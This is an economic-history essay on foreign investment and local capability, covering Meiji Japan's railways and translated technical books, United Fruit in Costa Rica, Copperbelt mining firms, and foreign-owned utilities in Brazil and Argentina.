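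Tang (2014), in *Railroad Expansion and Industrialization*, studied how the new railways affected firms by comparing prefectures that got their first station between 1884 and 1893 with those that got one later, excluding unusually large, small or remote prefectures. In the prefectures with early stations, the average firm's capital rose by about 19,400 yen, nearly doubling. The margin of error is wide, so this is only weak evidence, though the result was stronger when Tang looked only at Japan's main island.

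Railways changed where firms were located but not the total number of firms. Prefectures with large populations gained firms, especially factories, and prefectures with long coastlines lost them, perhaps because inland places no longer depended on slow coastal ships. Sailing the 1,000 km from Tokyo to the southern island of Kyushu had taken a month or more. Tang's comparison found bigger firms in more populous places, but it is less clear whether railways added much to national output in those early years.

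Tang argues that the timing of the lines was close to random because most prefectures were going to be connected eventually and, according to official reports, mountains caused the delays. But in 1883 the prefectures about to get railways already had about a third more people and nearly twice as many firms as those that would wait.

Cheap transport probably helped factories adopt steam power, since steam engines need coal, which travelled mostly by rail and ship. Yamasaki (2017), in *Essays on development economics and Japanese economic history*, collected factory-level records of steam engines. Using the cheapest routes between destinations, as the studies of Indian cities and Bosnian villages did, Yamasaki found that factories with railway access adopted more steam power. Yamasaki argues that steam power in turn drew workers out of farming and into towns. This links railways to local capability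 more closely than most railway studies do, because factories needed people to run and repair the engines.

Railways also created less demand for Japanese suppliers than one might expect, because the railway companies relied on imported iron and steel for decades. Tang notes that domestic producers benefited only after the government took over the railways in 1907 and guaranteed to buy from these producers.

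### Technical books in Japanese

Books could reach far more people than foreign engineers could teach in person, but in 1870 almost nobody outside Europe and North America could read about modern industry in their own language. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

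Around 1860, Japanese also lacked standard terms for technologies such as the steam engine and the telegraph, and readers would be lost if each translator invented different ones. The government set up the Institute of Barbarian Books, which published a small English-Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger one followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as *denshin* for "telegraph", from the characters for "electric" and "message". The number of new words entering Japanese rose from around 100 a year to more than 1,000.

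Japanese publishers produced 8 translations of Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and by 1900 there were 608. Of the translators whose careers Juhász and colleagues could trace, 74 percent worked for the government. A private publisher had little reason to pay for a translation that a rival could soon paraphrase. Including original works, the national library's technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870.

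A lack of technical books in Japanese slowed the founding of one early cotton mill. A lord in southern Japan obtained an English book on cotton spinning, but his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, could read Dutch and not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa. Large mills later taught their workers from Japanese translations of catalogues from Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines.

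To test whether books mattered more generally, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had the most to learn. They compared the words in 460 English technical manuals, sorted by industry, with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852. If a manual and the patents use the same terms in similar proportions, the new inventions were probably relevant to that industry. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of word frequencies:

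$$\text{relevance} = \frac{P \cdot M}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert M \rVert}$$

where $P$ lists how often each word occurs in the patents and $M$ how often it occurs in the manuals, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. The score is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use them in identical proportions. Textile yarn scored about 0.15 and lead 0.007.

Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this scale increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. In countries where most people spoke none of the four main technical languages, high-scoring industries grew 7 points a year slower than other industries. In countries where most people spoke one, they grew less than 1 point a year faster.

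The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, high-scoring industries lagged in Japan, as they did in the rest of Asia. By 1895, after the books had arrived, these industries were growing significantly faster. Manufactured goods rose from about a fifth of Japanese exports in 1883 to around 60 percent in 1896, nearly forty years after the country had opened to trade.

This is good evidence that Japan learned something in the 1880s that let it compete in modern industries, but I am less sure that the books were the cause. The railway network also grew sixteenfold between 1882 and 1892. The first children to go through compulsory schooling, which began in 1872, were reaching working age, and engineers trained at the new colleges were starting their careers. Any of these changes could have helped cotton spinning more than lead mining. Juhász and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for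 how much steam power each industry used, which makes railways and coal a less likely explanation. The effect of schooling is harder to separate from that of the books, because people had to be able to read to use a translated manual.

In the 1950s China's premier Zhou Enlai, who had studied in Japan, launched a similar effort to produce technical books. The number in China rose from about 1,000 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but sustained growth came only after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the political disasters under Mao Zedong for the delay and conclude that technical books are necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient.

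### What each country learned

By 1910 both China and Japan had modern cotton mills. According to figures that Juhász and colleagues quote from the economic historian Gregory Clark, Japanese mills got 96 percent as much output from their capital as British mills in spinning and 98 percent as much in weaving. The figures for Chinese mills were 79 and 66 percent. Japan had built all of its mills since the 1860s, while China had been open to Western trade since 1842.

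People in China learned from foreigners largely by being near them. Many people in Shanghai worked for foreign firms, copied their methods and used foreign courts. People in inland towns might get cheaper loans, but they were unlikely to see a steam engine, since only 13 prefectures had any in 1899. In Japan, the government paid foreigners to teach, then spread what they knew through schools and books that people anywhere in the country could use. By 1890, 91 percent of boys and 72 percent of girls were enrolled in elementary school.

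China and Japan differed in much besides domestic control, so comparing them can't show that domestic control made the difference. By 1884 the Japanese government collected about eight times as much tax per person as the Chinese government, mostly thanks to a land tax introduced in 1873. Japan spent 11 percent of its 1880 budget on education, and China would have needed nearly nine-tenths of its revenue to spend as much per person. The Qing had kept taxes low since long before the Opium War, so foreigners did not cause China's fiscal weakness, although the indemnities they imposed made it worse. China also had about ten times as many people as Japan and had lived through one of the deadliest civil wars in history.

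Domestic control may also have been a result of a capable state as much as a cause of industrialization. A government strong enough to run its own schools and customs was better able to keep foreigners from running them. A more capable state than China's could therefore explain both Japan's independence and its factories.

The two cases were also not independent. Japanese officials saw China's defeat in the First Opium War, which led reformers such as Sakuma Shozan to start planning how to absorb Western science. Japan might have moved more slowly if China had not lost first. The contrast in control is also one of degree, since Japan had treaty ports and foreign courts for about forty years and China ran its own arsenals.

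## Company-built infrastructure in Costa Rica and the Copperbelt

In Shanghai, foreign firms competed with one another, and Chinese merchants could watch them and open businesses nearby. In the banana lands of Costa Rica and the copper-mining areas of central Africa, one foreign company often built the houses and clinics for a whole district, and sometimes the schools and the railway too. It built them for its own business, and most of the people who used them were its workers. Economists have still found lasting gains in the areas around two of these companies, apparently because both had trouble finding and keeping workers.

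### The banana concession

In the 1880s the Costa Rican government gave the American contractor Minor C. Keith 3,333 km² of undeveloped land in exchange for building a railway from the capital to the Caribbean coast. Around five thousand workers died from the dangers and diseases of the tropical forest during construction. Keith planted bananas along the track to feed the rest, and then tried exporting them. The export business grew into the United Fruit Company of Boston, which held the concession from 1899 to 1984. By 1950 the company accounted for 58 percent of Costa Rica's exports and employed about 7 percent of the country's workers.

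Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, found that the United Fruit Company raised living standards on its land in Costa Rica and that the gains outlasted the company. They used a regression discontinuity design to compare households inside and outside the concession. This design would not work along most of the boundary, because the company considered terrain when choosing its land, so the terrain differs on either side.

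One stretch of the border is different. The contract was vague, and the company and the government disagreed about which land it covered. In 1904 the legislature declared a disputed tract state property and banned its sale back to the company. Hardly anyone lived there, so officials chose a border that was easy to recognise, the Reventazón River. They also avoided splitting existing plots, so in places the border runs in straight lines on one side of the river or the other.

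Land quality therefore had little to do with which side of the concession boundary a field was on. Within 5 km of this stretch, the land averages 38.6 metres above sea level inside the concession and 38.2 metres outside, and slope and temperature also match. The people on the two sides probably didn't differ much at the start either, since the 1864 census counted only 545 inhabitants on the entire Caribbean coast.

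### Poverty on either side

The censuses of 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011 cover the company's last decade and the 27 years after it left. Because most of them did not ask about income, the researchers counted a household as poor if it did not meet at least one of four basic needs: housing, sanitation, children's schooling, and having enough earners, with enough education, to support the family.

Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2019) reported in an earlier draft of the study, *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, that households in the former concession were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, averaged over the four censuses. That is about a quarter of the 48 percent poverty rate among all the households they studied. The largest difference was in housing. The difference in sanitation was too small to distinguish from zero.

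Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in the *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"*, tested this result in several ways. They drew false borders 2 and 4 km either side of the real one and found no jump in poverty at any of them. To check whether the river itself explained the gap, they compared only households on the opposite side of the river from most of their side of the border, and the gap remained. In satellite images, the old company land is 21 percent brighter at night, which suggests output is about 6 percent higher there. An estimate based on household surveys puts income per person 9.6 percent higher.

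It is less clear how quickly the gains faded. The 2019 draft reports that 63 percent of the gap in poverty closed in the three decades after the company left, while a Cato Institute summary of the study gives 54 percent. But the supplement covers a larger group of 13,850 households, along every part of the boundary where the land is similar on both sides, and there the gap barely closed, from 10.2 points in 1973 to 9.5 points in 2011. Poverty in the whole group fell from 71 to 36 percent over the same years, so the relative advantage of the company's former land had grown. However, the 1973 estimate has a wide margin of error.

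The gap does not seem to come from the company attracting more capable people. In the 1927 census, people who had moved to districts where the company owned land were less likely to be literate or to own property than people who had moved elsewhere. The gap could also have widened without anyone gaining if the company made its neighbours poorer. Méndez and Van Patten found that households just outside the border were better off in 1973 than those in other rural areas, but this is weak evidence because the comparison rests on only seven census blocks.

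As with China's treaty ports, the comparison also leaves out costs to the country as a whole, such as the land Costa Rica gave up and the profits that went to foreign shareholders.

### Why a fruit company paid for schools

The company gave most of its workers free housing, ran three hospitals in Costa Rica by 1942 and had built 62 primary schools there by 1955. Between 1947 and 1963 it spent an average of 23 percent more per pupil than the government. From 1907 to 1917, the years for which records survive, its hospitals spent more than twice as much on each worker or family member as on other patients. Workers paid for some of this through a 2 percent deduction from their wages.

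The company required its workers to live on the plantation and discouraged outsiders from entering, partly to keep out malaria. This probably explains why living standards change so abruptly at the border. It also limited spillovers from the schools and clinics, since people a few kilometres away could seldom use them.

An employer with this much control would normally hold wages down. Economists call a dominant buyer, such as the only employer in an area, a monopsony. Suppose a plantation pays 100 workers $10 a day each and would have to offer $11 to attract 110. Everyone would get the higher rate, so the daily wage bill would rise from $1,000 to $1,210. Each of the ten extra workers would cost the company $21 a day but take home only $11. Unless each of them adds at least $21 a day to the value of the harvest, the company is better off keeping 100 workers at $10.

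The company's power depends on how reluctant people are to move. If an extra 10 cents a day were enough to bring in the ten workers, the wage bill would rise by only $111, or $11.10 for each new worker. A company in that position has to pay people close to what they produce, even if it is the only employer in the area.

United Fruit's workers could leave, and many did. Coffee growers elsewhere in Costa Rica paid well at harvest time. In their 1922 report, the company's managers complained that one division had replaced its entire workforce within a year, and that workers left once they had learned the job and saved some money. This may explain why the company did not rely on higher wages. Better-paid workers could save faster and leave sooner, whereas housing and schools were useful only to families that stayed.

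By 1925 the company had a new president, and that year's report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for married men's families. "We must take an interest in our people", the managers wrote, if they hoped to keep them. Heavy spending began in 1927, stopped during the Depression and resumed in the late 1930s. The company may have stopped because workers had fewer places to go, or because it was short of money.

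Workers seem to have won these benefits more by leaving, or threatening to, than by organising. Méndez and Van Patten describe unions that were small and mostly ineffective, and the Caribbean side had no major strikes after the 1940s. Costa Rican politics helped keep workers free to leave, since many of the elite grew coffee, needed pickers and so had reason to oppose restrictions on movement. In Colombia, armed forces stopped United Fruit's workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga, which are now among the country's poorest cities. The contrast fits the idea that workers gained from being free to leave, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

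### Testing the explanation

The company's records do not break down spending by location, so Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten used poverty in 2011 as a substitute. If the company spent more where workers had better alternatives, its former land should be less poor in those places. For each part of the concession, they found the nearest outside district suitable for coffee and predicted its 1973 wages from its climate and terrain. They used predicted wages because actual wages could include increases that the company itself had caused nearby.

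Places with better alternatives were less poor in 2011, which supports the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain. According to the draft, a 10 percent better alternative goes with only a 0.01 percent lower chance of being poor, and its authors call the calculation "heroic". The Cato Institute summary gives a far larger figure of 2.1 points less poverty for each point by which the alternative improved. Places near good coffee land may also have prospered for other reasons, such as better roads or markets.

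Black Costa Ricans lived mainly near the Caribbean and were not free to move to the Pacific coast. In the 2000 and 2011 censuses, Méndez and Van Patten found that poverty was 14 points lower on former company land for other households, but only about 7 points lower for Black households. This is what one would expect if people who couldn't leave had less bargaining power. However, discrimination inside the company could produce the same pattern, and the difference between the two poverty gaps is within the margin of error. The difference is clearer for the number of unmet needs.

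### When workers cannot move

To estimate the effect on the whole country, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a model in which each generation chooses where to live. The share of people born in place $i$ who settle in place $j$ is

$$\frac{(W_j/\lambda_{ij})^{\theta}}{\sum_n (W_n/\lambda_{in})^{\theta}}$$

where $W$ measures how good life is in a place, counting wages, prices, and schools and clinics per person. $\lambda$ is the cost of moving, and $\theta$ measures how strongly people respond to differences between places. The draft estimates $\theta$ at 5.1 from records of migration within Costa Rica.

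Suppose there are only two places, the plantation and a coffee district, moving is free, and 1,000 workers are split evenly between them. If the company makes life on the plantation 10 percent worse, its workforce shrinks from 500 to about 370. With $\theta$ half as large, the company keeps about 430. If $\theta$ is zero, workers never move in response and the company keeps all 500, so it has no reason to treat them well.

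The company in the model can pay its workers in wages or in schools and clinics, which also make workers more productive. The table compares the company's effects when it is the only employer on its land and when it has to compete for workers there.

| Effect of the company's presence | Only employer | Competing employers |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and clinics on its land | +38.1% | +11.2% |
| Wages on its land | −7.8% | +14.9% |
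| Welfare on its land | +22.9% | +19.1% |
| Welfare in the whole country | +2.8% | +2.0% |

A sole employer pays lower wages than competing employers would but builds much more, and workers end up better off. This result depends on the assumption that schools and clinics raise productivity. Without that assumption, workers are better off under competition. The company's benefit to the country also shrinks as the government becomes better able to collect taxes, and eventually becomes a loss, because the state could have built the clinics itself without anyone holding down wages.

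If workers had been half as mobile, the company would have lowered national welfare by 6 percent instead of raising it by nearly 3 percent. These figures come from the 2019 draft and deserve some caution. The model was tuned to reproduce the poverty gap at the border, so matching that gap does not confirm it. The abstract of the version published in 2022 makes the narrower claim that the company invested more where workers were more mobile.

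### Two copper companies

The Copperbelt spans the border between today's Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. Under colonial rule, the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga held a monopoly on copper mining on the Congolese side. In British-ruled Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, several companies mined copper, including the Rhokana Corporation, which the South African firm Anglo American formed in 1931.

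*Corporations as the State* (Dries 2025) uses a separate regression discontinuity for each company's concession. Places inside Union Minière's former concession are more urban today, and people there are wealthier, healthier and better educated. Women there also have more say over household spending. Dries finds nothing comparable for Rhokana.

Dries then compares the two discontinuities. In an invented example, if people inside Union Minière's boundary have a year more schooling than those just outside, and the gap at Rhokana's boundary is 0.2 years, Dries would attribute the other 0.8 years to something Union Minière did differently. Dries concludes that this was its labour policy. Union Minière encouraged workers to settle permanently with their families, and Rhokana did not.

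Union Minière treated its workers harshly at first. Juif and Frankema (2016), in *From Coercion to Compensation*, describe recruiters who visited villages with soldiers and gave each chief a quota of men to supply. Some recruits travelled to the mines in chains, and between 1913 and 1917 the annual death rate among miners ranged from 7 to 14 percent. In 1922 the colonial government legalised whipping to make workers fulfil their contracts.

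The policy changed when labour became scarcer. In the early 1920s about half of Union Minière's miners came from Northern Rhodesia. In 1925 the government there limited how many workers could leave, because it wanted to keep them for its own new mines. Union Minière responded with three-year contracts, which became compulsory in 1927. It lent single men money for a bride price, paid a bonus for each baby and gave schoolchildren three meals a day. The number of women per 100 men in its compounds rose from 28 in the early 1920s to 82 after 1950. By 1950 more than half of its workers had been there for over ten years.

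In the published version of their article, Juif and Frankema give three reasons why the Rhodesian mines did much less than Union Minière to provide housing, schools and medical care. Migrants came steadily without being recruited. The colonial government opposed permanent settlement because it feared cutting Africans off from their villages. And white miners defended a colour bar that kept Africans out of skilled jobs, which left less reason to train them. The Rhodesian mines paid about as well as Union Minière, partly because the companies had agreed in 1932 not to compete on wages. On both sides of the border, miners' wages bought roughly five times as much in the late 1950s as in the early 1920s.

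### What else differed

A study of two companies can't easily show that labour policy was the cause, because the companies differed in many other ways. The Belgian colonial state owned most of Union Minière and supported it, and Catholic missions ran its schools. Its ore was far richer, and most of its mines were open pits, where it was easier to replace European specialists. It also started producing copper about twenty years before Rhokana, so it had more time to have lasting effects.

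Comparing people on either side of each boundary removes some of these differences, since both groups lived under the same colonial government. It does not remove those that applied mainly inside a concession, such as the missions or the longer history of mining. The Rhokana comparison could also mislead if some of the land just outside the boundary belonged to other copper companies. People there would have had similar jobs and housing, so the comparison would show little difference even if mining had helped everyone. This problem would not arise for Union Minière, which had no rival copper companies in the Congo.

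Copperbelt Province still has the third-highest GDP per person in Zambia, although its economy shrank between 2015 and 2022, according to the IGC's *Unlocking economic prosperity in the Zambian Copperbelt*. So the lack of a gap at Rhokana's boundary does not mean that mining left the Zambian side poor.

### Needing workers who can leave

Costa Rica and the Copperbelt suggest that a foreign owner invests in local people when it needs them and they have somewhere else to go. Neither condition seems to be enough alone. Rhodesian miners regularly went home to farm after a few months, but others kept arriving, so the mines had little reason to build for families. Rubber companies in the Congo Free State, the colony King Leopold II of Belgium held before 1908, badly needed workers but used violence to get them. Montero and Lowes's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* finds that people inside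 the old rubber concessions, whose borders were arbitrary, now have worse education, wealth and health than people outside them.

Union Minière's workers were less free than the Rhodesians, yet they got better schools and clinics, so labour scarcity seems to have mattered more there than freedom to leave. Within the company, however, freer workers were paid more. In 1928 volunteers could start at 2.50 francs a day and work up to 25, while men recruited from Ruanda-Urundi, a neighbouring Belgian-controlled territory, started at 1.50 francs and reached 3 after two and a half years. Juif and Frankema attribute the volunteers' higher pay to competition from the mines across the border.

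Forced labour has not always left people worse off in the long run. In Java, the Dutch forced some villages to grow sugar cane, and the economists Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found that those villages later did better than others because the sugar factories brought industry with them. A company can therefore leave gains behind without having to win over its workers, if what it builds attracts other businesses. (As an inference about AI, a data centre needs few permanent staff, so its owner would have little reason to invest in local people as United Fruit did.)

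### Limits on training

Even companies that invested heavily in their workers trained them mainly for the jobs the companies wanted done. On United Fruit's former land, people who had not migrated were 4.8 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to have finished primary school, but no more likely to have finished secondary school. The company did not run secondary schools. It offered to pay for the last two years of a child's secondary education if the parents could afford to send the child to the United States for the first two, but few families could take advantage of this.

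Union Minière went further and trained Congolese workers to replace Europeans, partly because it paid Europeans in sterling while the Belgian franc was losing value. By 1940 it had about one white worker for every 17 Africans, compared with one for every 8 in the Rhodesian mines. But in 1958 visitors from Northern Rhodesia reported that no African had yet been judged fit to do a European supervisor's job, and the colonial authorities had restricted Africans' access to higher education. When President Mobutu nationalised the mines in 1966 and 1967, the Congo still needed Union Minière's technical help to run them.

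## Foreign-owned electricity, telephone and water companies

The foreign companies that ran power stations, trams and telephones sold to the general public, who had few alternatives, whereas United Fruit and Union Minière built mainly for their own workers. Who gained therefore depended mostly on the prices each company could get the host government to accept.

### How foreign firms came to own the wires

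A power company has to buy generators and string wires before it can sell anything, and it can't fund its growth from its own profits. According to *Bilateral and Multilateral Aid as a Source of Capital* (Hausman, Neufeld and Schreiber, 2008), poorer countries had too little domestic capital to pay for electric utilities even in their largest cities. The first outside investors were electrical manufacturers and their affiliates, which could also sell generators to the new utilities. Holding companies and other financial firms followed.

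Nelles's *Financing the Development of Foreign-Owned Electrical Systems in the Americas, 1890-1929* compares three kinds of investor: European industrial banks, Canadian financial syndicates and American holding companies. A holding company owns controlling stakes in many local firms and raises money by selling its own shares and bonds at home. American & Foreign Power, which an affiliate of General Electric set up in 1923, bought utilities this way across much of Latin America and in India and China. Such companies often ran trams too, since trams used electricity by day and lamps used it at night. The American telephone company ITT built up a similar group of subsidiaries, including ones in Cuba, Chile and southern Brazil.

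These purchases were part of a wider boom. According to an official count reproduced by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), American companies had about $7.5 billion in direct investments abroad at the end of 1929, nearly half of all private long-term American investment abroad. These direct investments included electric utilities in Canada, Cuba and elsewhere.

Foreigners owned most Latin American power companies until after the Second World War. Uruguay, where the state set up its own company in 1912, was the main exception. *Global Electrification*, by Hausman, Hertner and Wilkins, estimates the foreign-owned share country by country for four periods, but its notes label several of the figures an "educated guess".

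Better figures exist for a few countries. In Cuba, American & Foreign Power's subsidiary sold about nine-tenths of the electricity in the 1950s. *From Foreign to State Investment in the Brazilian Electric Power Sector* (Saes and Loureiro, 2012) reports that the Brazilian state had only 6.8 percent of generating capacity in 1952 and that two foreign groups dominated the rest. Mexico's state power company grew much earlier, and by 1960 it had 54 percent of capacity, against 25 percent for the foreign-owned Mexican Light and Power and 12 percent for American & Foreign Power. The Mexican government bought out both foreign companies that year.

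Foreign ownership had almost disappeared from the industry worldwide by 1978.

### The obsolescing bargain

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained why such investments tend to end badly for the investor, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). The pattern also applies to mines and oil wells.

Suppose a power station costs 100 million to build and 5 million a year to run. A foreign company that could earn 12 percent on its money elsewhere won't build it unless it expects customers to pay at least 17 million a year. Before construction, the company is in a strong position because the government wants electricity, has no money of its own and may have no other bidder. The government therefore agrees to rates that bring in 17 million a year.

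Once the station is running, the company can't move it. If the machinery could be sold only as scrap, for 10 million, the company would earn 1.2 million a year by closing the station and investing the proceeds elsewhere. It is therefore better off staying as long as customers pay more than 6.2 million a year. The government can cut rates by more than 60 percent before the company would leave.

A government's bargaining power also depends on whether local staff can run the plant. In the first years only the company's engineers may know how, so a threat to seize the plant is empty. The threat becomes more credible as local staff learn the work. Training local engineers weakens the owner's position, so the owner has a reason to keep the senior posts for foreigners.

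Customers gain up to 10.8 million a year from the lower rates, and if the owners are foreign, the country gains as well. But the company won't build a second station. Suppose demand is growing and each new station would supply electricity worth 25 million a year to its users. If they paid the old rates of 17 million, they would gain 8 million a year from each station. If low rates keep two stations from being built, users lose 16 million a year, more than they gained from cheaper power. Forcing rates down therefore benefits the country only if demand is growing slowly or the state can build the next station itself.

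Investors know all this in advance. They can ask for higher rates at the start, link those rates to gold or the dollar, or count on their own government to defend them. They can also hold back new investment, so a country that badly needs more electricity has less power over the company than one that already has enough. Contracts can reduce the problem by settling the terms of a takeover in advance, as India's railway contracts did. (As an inference about AI, a host government could gain this kind of hold over a data centre on its soil, but not over an AI service that the owner can switch off from abroad.)

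### Price controls and nationalisation in Brazil

Saes writes in *Energia elétrica e diplomacia* that in 1945 two foreign groups controlled the generation and distribution of electricity in Brazil, and that the government played very little part. Brazilian Traction, Light and Power, a Canadian company that Brazilians called Light, served Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. American & Foreign Power had arrived in the 1920s and bought companies in smaller cities and several state capitals.

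Early contracts had let the companies tie part of their rates to the price of gold, which protected them when the Brazilian currency fell. The government abolished these gold clauses in 1933, and its Water Code of 1934 based rates on a plant's original cost. Inflation then reduced the real value of the companies' allowed returns. For example, a 10 percent return on a plant that cost 100 million is 10 million a year, however much prices rise. After prices triple, that 10 million buys a third of what it used to, and a new plant costs 300 million.

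Governments in many countries intervened in electricity prices during the 1930s, and many also restricted the transfer of profits abroad. Still, Schröter and Segreto find in *Global Electrification in Depression and War, 1930-1945* that foreign investors sold very little. This fits Vernon's account, since an investor that cannot move its plant does better to stay and collect what it can.

Demand for electricity soared after the war as Brazil's cities and factories grew, and by the early 1950s shortages were severe enough to threaten growth. An EBSCO reference article describes blackouts, rationing and long waits for telephones under foreign-owned companies. The companies blamed nationalist politicians who refused to let them raise rates. Nationalists replied that the companies had taken their profits and neglected the country. Both complaints can be true, because a company that expects low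 rates has little reason to expand.

State and federal governments began to build power stations. The publicly owned share of capacity rose from 6.8 percent in 1952 to more than 54 percent in 1965, mostly through new dams. This made nationalisation easier, since the government no longer depended on foreign companies to build new power stations or supply the people to run them.

The takeovers began in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, where American companies had held concessions since the 1920s. Governor Leonel Brizola expropriated American & Foreign Power's electricity business there in 1959 and ITT's telephone company in 1962. *US companies in public grants* traces the history of both. The seizures caused a dispute with the United States, and Brazil's federal government eventually agreed to pay for American & Foreign Power's remaining Brazilian companies. It bought them for $135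 million after the military coup of 1964. Saes and Sasse argue that diplomacy shaped the company's path in Brazil from its arrival to its departure. The government also bought Light in 1979.

It is hard to say whether Brazilians would have been better off with higher rates and continued foreign ownership. Price controls applied across the country, so there is no obvious group of unaffected districts to use for comparison, unlike with India's railways.

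The evidence on local capability is also indirect, but it favours the state companies. American & Foreign Power had relied on its parent group in New York for much of its engineering and management. Brazil's state companies planned their own dams, which gave Brazilian engineers work they had seldom done before. Brazilian construction firms grew large by building these dams. The foreign owners also contributed some experience, as John Cotrim, the first head of the federal power company Furnas, had earlier worked for American & Foreign Power's Brazilian business. Many of the turbines and generators still came from foreign manufacturers or their Brazilian factories, so Brazil learned to design and run a power system before it learned to make all the machinery.

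### From foreign owners to foreign lenders

Nationalised utilities still needed foreign money. In 1948 the World Bank, which rich countries had set up to finance reconstruction and development, made its first loans for electrification, to two government-owned utilities in Chile. Hausman, Neufeld and Schreiber count $17.8 billion in World Bank commitments to 413 power projects in 86 countries between 1949 and 1982, with 37 percent of the money going to Latin America. The state now kept any profits, but it had to repay the loans even if the power stations didn't earn enough to cover them.

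Governments that owned utilities were still tempted to hold rates down, because cheap electricity won votes, and this could leave a state company as short of money as a foreign one. By the 1980s the power industry accounted for up to a third of public investment in developing countries and a large part of their public debt. The World Bank began to attach conditions to its loans, such as prices that covered the cost of supplying additional power and managers whom politicians could not easily overrule. By the early 1990s it was promoting private ownership outright. Foreigners had thus regained some control over utilities as lenders, and private foreign companies soon followed.

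### Water and child deaths in Argentina

Argentina went further than most countries in privatising its utilities. From 1989 it transferred its telephones, electricity, gas and much of its water supply to private operators, often groups that included foreign companies. The largest water contract, for Buenos Aires, went in 1993 to Aguas Argentinas, a consortium led by the French company Lyonnaise des Eaux.

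*Water for Life*, by Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, uses difference-in-differences to compare deaths among young children in municipalities whose water companies were privatised with deaths in those that kept their existing arrangements. The private sector took over water companies serving about 30 percent of municipalities during the 1990s, at different times. Child mortality fell by 8 percent in areas that privatised, and by 26 percent in the poorest of them. An earlier draft put the overall fall at 5 to 7 percent.

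Privatised towns might have improved for some other reason, such as rising incomes, so the researchers looked at causes of death. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases, which dirty water spreads, fell after privatisation, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not. A general improvement in living conditions should have reduced both. The comparison is less able to rule out changes that mainly affect infections, such as a vaccination campaign or better treatment of diarrhoea that happened to reach the privatised towns first.

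The larger effect in poor areas makes sense because richer families were more likely to have piped water already, so they had less to gain when a company extended or repaired the network. It is also unusually clear that these gains went to local people, because a child's survival is not recorded as income in national accounts and can't be paid out to foreign shareholders.

The study doesn't show that foreign ownership was necessary, because it compares private operators, some of them Argentine, with public companies that had been short of money for years. A public company with the same budget and the same obligation to lay pipes might have saved as many children. The alternative in Argentina at the time, however, was a state with little money to spend.

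### Who kept the savings

Private owners usually cut costs, but who benefits depends on what happens to prices. Suppose a utility's costs fall from 100 million to 80 million a year while its customers still pay 100 million. The owners keep the whole 20 million, and if they are foreign, the country gains only the tax it collects. If a regulator cuts prices so that customers pay 85 million, customers save 15 million and the owners keep 5 million, which still gives them a reason to cut costs.

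Chisari, Estache and Romero (1999), in *Winners and Losers from the Privatization and Regulation of Utilities*, estimated how privatising and regulating utilities affected different income groups in Argentina. They used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations representing the whole economy, including households at different incomes, businesses and the government. They entered the efficiency gains companies had made after privatisation and solved the model with and without effective regulation. The gains from privatisation itself went mainly to people with high incomes, while the gains from effective regulation went mainly to people with low incomes, who tend to spend a larger share of their budgets on utilities.

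An earlier version of the study estimated the total gain at about 1.25 percent of GDP a year, of which regulation contributed about 0.35 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from the companies' savings, but whether poorer families received any of those savings depended mainly on regulation.

These results are simulated, and the model assumes that privatisation caused the efficiency gains, although new technology would have made telephone companies more productive under any owner. It also assumes that a government can simply choose to regulate effectively, but Argentina's regulators were new and often under political pressure.

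The prices customers paid varied. *The Reform of the Utilities Sector in Argentina* describes companies that raised tariffs unevenly while adding customers and improving quality. Household surveys suggest that access to utilities rose and prices fell overall, but that this did not significantly reduce poverty or inequality. The former state companies cut many jobs, and new private jobs replaced only some of them.

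The form of regulation affects how hard companies try to cut costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator sets prices that cover a company's costs plus a fixed profit, so lower costs soon mean lower prices and the owners gain little. A price cap fixes the maximum price for several years, and the owners keep whatever they save until the next review. India's guaranteed railway companies, like companies under rate-of-return regulation, had less incentive to save. *Have Consumers Benefited from the Reforms in the Electricity Distribution Sector* finds that private distributors in Latin America performed about 30 percent better than public ones, and that companies did better under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation.

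Price caps work only if the government sticks to them. If it cuts the cap as soon as a company earns a good profit, it has gone back to rate-of-return regulation, and if it freezes the cap during inflation, the company is in the same position as Light in the 1950s. *Revisiting Private Participation, Governance, and Electricity Sector Performance in Latin America* reports that electricity became more affordable in countries with high private participation, and that independent regulators seemed to strengthen the effect. But countries that can keep a regulator independent probably govern other things well too, so the stronger effect may not be due to the regulators alone.

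### How the Buenos Aires concession ended

Aguas Argentinas won its contract by offering to charge about 27 percent less than the public company had. In 1994, about a year after taking over, it obtained a 13.5 percent price increase, and a broader renegotiation followed in 1997. A bidder can gain by offering an unrealistically low price if it expects to renegotiate once it is running the network and would be disruptive for the government to replace. The bargain can therefore also shift in the investor's favour after the contract is signed, at least for a while.

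Since 1991 Argentine law had fixed one peso at one dollar, and the company had borrowed heavily in dollars. In January 2002 the government ended the fixed rate, converted utility tariffs into pesos at one to one and froze them. Within months a dollar cost more than three pesos, so 100 pesos collected from customers, which had been enough to repay $100 of debt, could now repay less than $33.

The government and the company argued for four years about raising the tariffs. In 2006 the government cancelled the contract, complaining of poor water quality and missed investment targets, and handed the network to a new state company, AySA. The French-led investors took Argentina to arbitration at the World Bank's investment tribunal, which awarded them $405 million in 2015.

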